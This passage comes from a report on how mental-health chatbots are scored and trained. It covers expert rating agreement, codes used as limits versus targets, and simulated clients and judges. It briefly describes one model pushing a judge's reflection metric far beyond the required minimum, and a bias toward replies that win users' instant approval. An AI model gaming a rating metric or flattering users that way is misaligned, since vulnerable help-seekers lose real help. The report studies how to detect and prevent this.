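Readers cannot tell whether the experts' agreement was moderate or barely above chance unless they know how many responses the experts accepted. A company that optimises a model toward such ratings should publish the chance-corrected agreement for each type of problem.

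In further work, OpenAI used users' preferences only to check that a safety feature had not made ordinary conversations worse. The feature, called safety summaries, helps ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over the course of a conversation. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is a sensible use of preference data, although people in everyday chats are not the ones the feature is meant to protect.

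OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Long conversations are a good place to look for stock phrases and growing agreement. But the tests could have the same weaknesses as other simulations unless OpenAI compares the results with what happens to real users.

### What developers could do instead

**Codes are better used as limits than as targets.** Training toward a target rewards every increase in the score, whereas a limit matters only when the model crosses it. On the invented curve, a developer who stopped at a score of 1.5 would keep nearly all the benefit and avoid the losses at 4. None of these studies compares limits with targets, so the case for limits rests on this reasoning.

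The Judge in *PAIR-SAFE* set only a low minimum ratio of reflections to questions, yet one model went far beyond it. A developer who wants to prevent over-optimisation therefore also needs a maximum, or an instruction to leave a reply alone once it is good enough. Limits work better for clear faults, such as blaming the user or ignoring a refusal, than for reflections, because nobody knows where the maximum for reflections should be.

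**Separate scores for each behaviour show trade-offs that a single total hides.** When a developer adds everything into one score, a model can make up for ignoring a question by reflecting more. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with Evoke-Sim, MIBot scored higher than MI-Evoke on Empathy, complex reflections and reflections per question, but was far less successful at moving clients towards change. A developer has to know which of these results matters before choosing between the two models.

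Jafari and colleagues recommend checking how well experts agree on each behaviour and averaging their scores only where agreement is adequate. That test would have ruled out averaging any of the psychiatrists' scores. More scales also do not guarantee more information. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the two scales mostly recorded one impression. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were also strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were almost unrelated (0.05), so the same label can mean different things depending on who gave it.

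Developers could have a chatbot ask whether someone wants ideas or a listener, then score its reply against the answer. The score would reward the chatbot for giving advice when people want it and holding back when they don't. This would take little effort, but none of these studies tests it as a training method.

A chatbot should also limit how far it follows users' wishes. A man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him may want the chatbot to agree. His preferences should determine how much it listens and advises, but not whether it confirms the belief. Developers can reduce the bias towards replies that win instant approval by asking users again days later whether the conversation helped, though many will not reply.

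To preserve disagreement between experts, Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that developers store it with each rating. A model can then learn to predict how each kind of expert would score a reply. When the predictions diverge, as they might on suicide, the developer can have the chatbot act more cautiously or bring in a person. Developers could also treat help-seekers as a separate group of raters, which would show where their scores conflict with the experts'.

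Keeping the disagreement between experts doesn't determine which reply to send. Jafari and colleagues think a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers, but admit that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not know who will use it next. Strict disclaimers may discourage dependence, but they may also drive away people who have nowhere else to go. The developer has to choose between those risks, and keeping the disagreement at least lets them do so openly.

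Developers can test the model outside the loop it was trained in, use different models for the counsellor, the client and the judge, and include difficult clients in training. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on both cooperative and difficult conversations, its helpfulness score with difficult clients rose from 1.34 to 1.84. Training on cooperative conversations alone raised it to 1.58. But these scores came from the same kind of simulated client and the same judge, so they do not show that people would notice a difference.

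A developer could test directly for over-optimisation by saving several versions of a model as its code score rises. Help-seekers would compare two versions' replies to their own messages, without knowing which version wrote which, and say some weeks later whether the conversation had helped. If the code score kept rising while help-seekers' preference for the newer versions or their later reports of benefit levelled off or fell, the developer would know where to stop training.
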